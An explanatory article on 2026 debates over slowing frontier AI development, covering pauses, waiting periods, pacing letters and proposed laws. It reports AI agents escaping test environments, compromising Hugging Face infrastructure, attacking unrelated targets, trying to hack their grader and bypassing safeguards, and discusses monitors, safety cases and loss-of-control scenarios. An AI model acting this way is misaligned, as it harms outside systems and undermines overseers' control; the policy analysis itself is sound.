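# AI Developers' Calls to Slow Down, and the Dispute over Guardrails and Brakes

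## What a developer can slow, and how the question arose

In 2026, the heads and some employees of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) publicly called for it to advance more slowly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also held back some of their own work. On 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's two leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Others in industry and government disagreed. Some want safeguards without a slowdown, or think a worried company is free to stop on its own. Others object to letting the companies set the pace at all.

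Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly would slow down. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes each model through several steps and can hold back at any of them.

### The steps from training to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. GPT-2, an early case, learned by predicting the next word across 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The scale has grown since. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can slow down at this stage by delaying the start. In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its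 next model until January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Smaller research projects continued at Anthropic and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

In a reinforcement learning run, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, so successful behaviour becomes more frequent. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried out safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the large run restarted on 28 August, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

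Once a model works, the company's own staff can use it, and this internal deployment may come well before any customer sees the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that develop them. Much of that use is for AI research. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's own count reported by Fortune (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Under Anthropic's November measures, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, and as Business Standard described the rule, it covers only that use.

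The next stage is release to people outside the company. In a limited release, the developer chooses who gets the model. In a general release, it opens the model to the public or to ordinary customers. A company can also release some of a model's abilities generally and limit access to others. OpenAI planned to make Astra available soon but give its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers before widening access for defenders.

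These steps can overlap. A developer may be selling one model, using a second internally and training a third, so a model's public release date is weak evidence of how fast research is moving.

### Why a late release need not slow research

Suppose a developer finishes training Model A on 31 January and lets its researchers use it from the next day. It plans to start selling Model A on 1 April and to begin pretraining its successor, Model B, on 1 June. The table shows how two different delays would affect these dates.

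| Event | Original plan | Release of A held for three months | Pretraining of B held for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers start using A | 1 February | 1 February | 1 February |
| General release of A | 1 April | 1 July | 1 April |
| Pretraining of B begins | 1 June | 1 June | 13 July |

If the developer holds Model A's release for three months, customers wait longer, but Model B's training still starts on schedule. By the time the public gets Model A, Model B has been in training for a month, and the developer's researchers have been using Model A throughout. Holding Model B's pretraining run does delay Model B. A 14-day wait on research use would move the date in the first row to 15 February. Whether the June date also moved would depend on how much of the preparation needed Model A.

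Real companies are more complicated than this. A late release loses revenue that would have paid for computing, and it delays whatever the developer would have learned from customers. But chips not yet serving customers can run experiments. Early delays do tend to carry through to the end. Two days before Astra's launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was some weeks late because "everything was paused" after a security incident in July, and because the company then took extra time over safety.

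The order of steps matters for safety checks too. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many developers' safety policies concentrated on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. But an AI model can do harm while its developer is still building it or using it in-house, and a test timed for launch comes too late to prevent that harm.

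### Pacing, pauses, guardrails and brakes

Pacing means deliberately keeping progress slower than it could be, without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the word this meaning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A pause stops a particular activity, such as training or release, for a time. A pause can also be a way of pacing. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, which slowed its research programme without stopping it. An announcement that a company has "paused" therefore means little unless it specifies which activity has stopped and for how long.

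In this debate, a guardrail is a measure that limits what a system or its developer may do and that, according to its supporters, does not slow development or release. A typical example is software that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack. A brake is a measure that is meant to slow development or release, or directly does so, such as postponing a training run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal but it doesn't have a brake pedal", a remark that The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* repeated in June 2026. Participants in the debate disagree about whether any serious guardrail leaves speed unchanged.

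Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next. Some writers use the term more strictly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserved it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human involvement, and added, "We are not there yet." Three months later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the strict meaning requires that humans play no part in the work, while the looser one requires only that AI do a substantial share of it.

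### What became of the earlier calls

Proposals to slow AI development predate the systems that prompted the calls of 2026. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is close enough or careful enough. Its next paragraph also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, which is in tension with the promise to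 stop competing.

OpenAI still cited the clause in 2023, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, left it out of the new statement of principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That goes slightly beyond the text. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not mention the old promise, and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. He also wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But the new text does not name a trigger or promise to help a competitor.

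OpenAI first held back in practice with GPT-2, by delaying the release of a model it had already trained. In February 2019 it published a much smaller version instead of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), because it worried about fake news articles, impersonation and spam. Amodei and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, helped write the announcement. OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

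OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Other groups had released larger language models by then, though OpenAI had noted in August that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were also withholding the large versions of GROVER, a comparable model.

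Altman has since called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. The lack of recorded misuse while OpenAI withheld the full model is weak evidence that he is right, since withholding it might have prevented misuse. The years after the release are better evidence. The delay limited access to a finished model but did not restrict research. OpenAI conceded in its 2019 announcement that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI as a whole.

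In 2023 the proposals shifted from the release of models to their training. That February, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it might "at some point" be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute (computing power) used to create new models. It also expected that coordination to slow down at critical junctures would likely be important. The next month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, quoted the sentence about compute in an open letter and replied, "That point is now." The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories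 could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Work on existing systems could continue, since the letter stated that it did not seek "a pause on AI development in general".

More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause. Six months later Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. The Decoder reported that Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who helped lead the effort, still considered the letter a success because it had brought the dangers of AI into mainstream discussion.

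OpenAI's February statement had concerned compute, but in May 2023 the company suggested limiting the growth of AI capability. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders wrote that the leading developers could agree to hold that growth at the frontier to a certain rate per year, with a new international agency behind the agreement. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, but it is much harder to measure. Altman and his co-founders rejected a complete halt. They argued that the cost of building such systems was falling and the number of builders was rising, so a halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

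The rate limit is still only a suggestion. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still left open whether the whole field should slow down as systems neared recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established", which implies that no shared bars existed yet. Promises by single companies also proved fragile. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

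### The summer of 2026

By mid-2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in June that it was delegating more and more of its AI development to them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Pachocki wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement, and he saw this as a reason for extreme caution. The companies are reporting on themselves, using their own metrics, and they benefit from looking advanced, but they are also best placed to see the change.

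The other development was a run of security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet without permission during testing and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases during evaluations, according to a September article in Business Standard. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

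The agents in the Hugging Face case were running in a cybersecurity test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its products, so a later launch date would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI therefore began with its research operation, stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 7 August it also slowed work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. In September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position.

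## Anthropic's case for slowing the frontier

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had asked for a way to slow AI development. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Some reporters took it for a demand to stop. Isidore (2026) reported it in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, under a headline about a "global freeze", and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

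Favaro and Clark had asked for less than that. They thought a slowdown "would likely be a good thing" if anyone could make it work, and they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause too if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), came closer to what they wrote, describing a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

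A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but they noted that such arrangements took decades to build. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

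Their urgency came from Anthropic's own records of how much AI development its model Claude now does. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

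Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. This judge preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore far better at carrying out research than at directing it. Favaro and Clark suspected that its judgement would improve as its other skills had.

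If AI systems came to build their own successors, the supply of computing power would largely set the speed of progress, and people would mostly supervise and check. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, a fault known as misalignment. Favaro and Clark warned that a misaligned model might pass this fault on to the model it designs, and that over several generations the fault could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. They also allowed that the models might solve the problem themselves or be wise enough to stop. They were less certain about this than about anything else in the piece.

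### The September essay

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to calling for a slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

He believes that AI is worth building because it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that refusing to build it would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also calls building it too fast reckless. The first reason he changed his mind about the current speed was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

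Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

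Those dates are a personal worry, and a reader can doubt them without rejecting the argument, which depends only on the weaker premise that capability is growing faster than control. The incident partly supports this premise. It shows that agents can organise themselves around a goal nobody gave them, but a single case cannot establish whether such behaviour becomes more or less common as models improve.

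Amodei argues that extra time would help now, although he thinks it would have achieved little in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

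Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps towards this:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. They check the company's training processes as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
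2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition law may obstruct the second step by forbidding rivals to agree on how fast to improve their products. Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. Because laws take time, he wanted the companies to begin setting standards together in the meantime.

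Amodei's plan avoids part of the difficulty that Favaro and Clark had described in June. They had wanted several countries to act together under verification that did not yet exist. Amodei divides the task into steps that need not come in strict order. One company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone, and a US law would bind American companies without a treaty. However, the early steps do not slow developers in other countries. Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a developer is keeping a promise about pace, but their presence alone does not slow development.

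### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic builds a technology it considers this dangerous. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers and governments behave, so a careful developer can reduce it for everyone. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", meaning that a developer shows a responsible practice is possible and something like market pressure spreads it. He does not mean racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

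Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and the record is mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators. But the February rollback of Anthropic's promise to pause shows that competition can also weaken the practices of the company that is supposed to set the example. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in his newsletter, thezvi, that the recruitment story is flawed too, because candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name a safety practice as their motive whether or not it influenced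 them.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better when Anthropic leads, because a leader has more influence, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doubts the strategy for this reason. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in exchange for standards that are too low.

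The concession also implies that setting an example is a poor way to spread a slowdown. A company that publishes a safety technique loses little of its lead, and rivals can easily copy the technique. But if the company slows down, it loses the lead itself, and with it some of the influence that was supposed to bring the others along. This may be why the November essay is mostly about legislation. Amodei wrote there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quotes.

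### Five principles for a law

Anthropic's earlier legislative proposals focused on finished models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei based his proposal on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, or reverse it. He expected that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but warned against adopting them before the evidence supported them.

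By 30 November he wanted legislation to reach the speed of development too. Amodei listed five elements that an effective law should contain at a minimum:

- a duty on companies to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit to keep AI from building its own successors unaided
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Assessments, audits and evaluators would let people outside a company see what it is doing. A speed limit would restrict how the company uses AI to build more AI, and pacing would apply to the growth of capability more generally. In September Amodei had said such regulation should keep capabilities "in balance with safety", which still requires a way to measure both.

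Mowshowitz supports the elements on information but doubts they would constrain anyone who wanted to evade them. Someone has to decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is adequate, and the major laboratories already test their models before release. He points to Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, and keeps a separate safety policy. A company can fully comply with a reporting requirement without learning anything from it. The objection is weaker against a fixed speed limit, because an inspector can check a date more easily than the quality of an argument.

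Congress has debated preemption, under which federal law would stop states from making their own rules on the same subject. In 2025, Amodei opposed a preemption attempt that would have blocked state laws without replacing them. He now argues that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reported, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress required a 60-day waiting period, for example, a state that could go further might require 90 days. Because he would give states this freedom in most areas but not all, his position leaves room for some preemption.

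Amodei wants existing liability law to remain fully in force. AI companies would be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new legislation. If a company passed every required audit and its model then helped someone shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue, and the court would still ask whether the company had been careful enough. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability is not enough on its own. Companies pay damages only after the harm is done, and they cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than they are worth.

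These principles are worth comparing with what Anthropic asks for in private. In the autumn, a draft bill that the company had been showing around Congress was leaked. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz judged it similar to, but weaker than, the FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal. He thought Amodei's eventual response was better than the company's first explanations, but he still found the situation troubling. The leak came before the November essay, so it does not show that Anthropic would now lobby for less than the five principles. The text of the next bill it supports will show whether it would.

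### Slowing down without stopping

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The first two reasons also count against slowing down, because any delay gives a rival time to catch up and postpones the cures that Amodei hopes for. Both effects grow with the length of the delay, whether it comes from a pause or a slowdown. A company that works at half speed for a year loses six months of progress, while one that stops completely for three months loses three. A short pause can therefore do less harm than a long slowdown.

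His own figures make the first reason harder to reconcile with his proposal. He wrote that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. In September he had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. If only American companies slowed down by that much, they would lose their whole lead. His position therefore depends on China slowing down too, or on export controls holding it back more than they do now, and he asks for both.

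His explanation of why 2023 was too early creates a different problem. If safety researchers could learn too little from that year's models, a pause would have left them with nothing useful to study. But he now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and researchers could keep studying them during a pause, without a more capable model. What was probably his best argument against a pause in 2023 therefore no longer applies, and he would need another to prefer a slowdown to a pause today.

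The belief that AI can be built safely is the reason that separates slowing down from stopping. Someone who thinks the work is feasible but rushed will want more time without a halt, while someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to do it will want to stop until somebody does. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief without explaining why he holds it, or how he would find out he was wrong in time to stop. The promise to stop has no stated trigger, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a more definite promise.

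The claim that a pause is "infeasible" is also not decisive, because the alternative might be even harder to verify. Favaro and Clark had explained that an international pause would be very hard to verify, but under an international speed limit, inspectors would have to measure the rate of development rather than check that it had stopped. Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replied that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions.

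Anthropic has not always ruled out a pause. In June it expected to join a temporary one if the others did so verifiably, and the stages of international agreement that Amodei set out in September ended in a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. Mowshowitz assumes that the November passage is about American companies, or Anthropic alone, stopping while China continues. He wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. A refusal to stop alone or permanently would be consistent with the rest of Amodei's case, but a rejection of every pause would contradict Anthropic's June statement and fit poorly with its current pause on the general release of new frontier models.

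### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five principles. It applies to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, meaning without human involvement. Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He does not think current models can do it, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he believes they could in the near future.

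The limit would legally require what Amodei calls a waiting period, similar to the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. The period starts when a company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, people study the model, and the company may use it for safety work but not to make later models more capable. Afterward, the company can use the model in research on its successor, and the next model to advance the frontier starts a new waiting period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

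Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial, and the company may lengthen it over time. Amodei says even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation.

If a company takes 120 days from putting a new model to work on research to finishing training the next one, it produces about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120) without a wait. A wait of 14, 60 or 90 days would lengthen the cycle by that full amount if all work on the successor stopped during it. The last column of the table instead assumes that work continues at half the speed the new model would have allowed.

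| Waiting period | Cycle if work stops | Generations a year if work stops | Generations a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The figures for a complete stop are an upper bound on the slowdown, because the company's researchers would keep working with its older models during the wait. If they worked at half speed, they would do 30 days' worth of work in a 60-day wait, so the cycle would grow to 150 days instead of 180.

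The assumption of half speed may be too pessimistic. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If that ratio holds for the newest model, researchers without AI would work at slightly more than half speed, and researchers with the previous model would work faster than that. The 14-day trial would then reduce Anthropic's pace by well under a tenth. Model generations are also an imperfect unit of progress, since a company that trains fewer models might make each one a larger advance.

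The wait would matter more if AI shortened the cycle, which is the case that worries Amodei. With a 30-day cycle, a 60-day wait with no work in between would cut a company's output from about 12 generations a year to 4, a loss of two thirds, compared with one third for a 120-day cycle. Continuing research with older models would reduce this loss too. But however fast the rest of the process became, a new model's abilities could not feed back into research for at least 60 days, and this feedback makes improvement accelerate.

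Much would depend on definitions. A company might claim that a model does not advance the frontier, or use an unfinished version for research before training officially ends and the wait begins. The exemption for safety work is also difficult to police. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A company could presumably do this kind of research on the first day of the wait because it counts as safety work, even though a better way of supervising strong models may also be a better way of training them.

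## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and laboratory staff asked for

On 12 September, within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly praised it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, but left open whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Their proposals suggest that they did not. Some would hold back training, while others would hold back the release of models. The call with the most named supporters would not slow anything by itself.

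### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

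Laboratory staff asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request this way. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was less accurate, reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Both people who want a slowdown next month and people who hope there will never be one can sign such a letter.

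The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. In the 28 July copy, 533 signatories, nearly half, worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The list is good evidence that senior people at rival companies share the worry, but not of how common it is among their colleagues, because nobody counted the people who declined to sign.

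Seventy signatories added personal comments on the first day, and their views differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to a sudden reaction to a crisis.

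They also disagreed about the government's role. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the US government became involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right thing to pace. He hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", but wrote that many frontier capabilities might already justify pacing because they have both harmful and beneficial uses. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands.

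Schulman signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet if she assumes that her rivals do not want to. Once she sees their names on the letter, she can propose an agreement with some hope that they will respond. The letter can have this effect even though its request is vague, but it can establish common knowledge only of what the signatories agreed on. They agreed that the tools should exist, without agreeing that anyone should use them soon.

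### What OpenAI's leaders said before November

OpenAI had already gone further in June, when Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). The aim was to let safety, alignment and society's defences keep up.

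In July, Altman agreed with many of the letter's principles and said that OpenAI researchers had helped draft it, according to Fortune (2026). He called the Hugging Face hack the first security event he had felt viscerally. By early September, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

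On 12 September Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, and in an interview released that day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Two days later he named two ways in which AI could go very badly. As The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarised them, people might lose control of the future to AI, or power might end up with a single person or company. A slowdown could reduce the first danger but increase the second if a few companies ran it, which was also Drago's worry.

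### Evidence before a training run

OpenAI's most specific rule about pace in these months applied to its own training. In August it held back its largest reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This was a conditional stop, which holds back the next step until a stated test or safeguard is in place.

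A more formal version of the same idea would require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. Before a reinforcement learning run, a developer might have to argue that the model cannot reach the internet from its training environment, that monitors would catch it trying, and that smaller runs with the same methods did not teach models to cheat. Critics could then attack each claim before the run started, a practice known as red-teaming. In November, Pachocki called for developers to agree on norms and transparency standards for red-teaming safety cases before a model's first use.

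Because the safety case comes before the training run, its evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models, and the larger model may behave differently. Pachocki himself expects methods for auditing alignment to get worse, and models to notice more often when someone is testing or training them. If he is right, an honest safety case will become harder to write with each generation of models. A rule of this kind would then slow development more and more, without anyone choosing the pace, unless the standard of evidence were lowered.

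### Pachocki's thresholds and perplexity

A conditional stop at one company does not bind its rivals. On 22 November, in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki proposed limits that all frontier developers would commit not to cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example he gave was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Such limits need a common measure of capability, and he proposed using perplexity together with other measurements.

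Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, with 1 being a perfect score. The model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. Suppose it gave the actual next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability of all three together is 1/64. The typical probability per token is the cube root of that, 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

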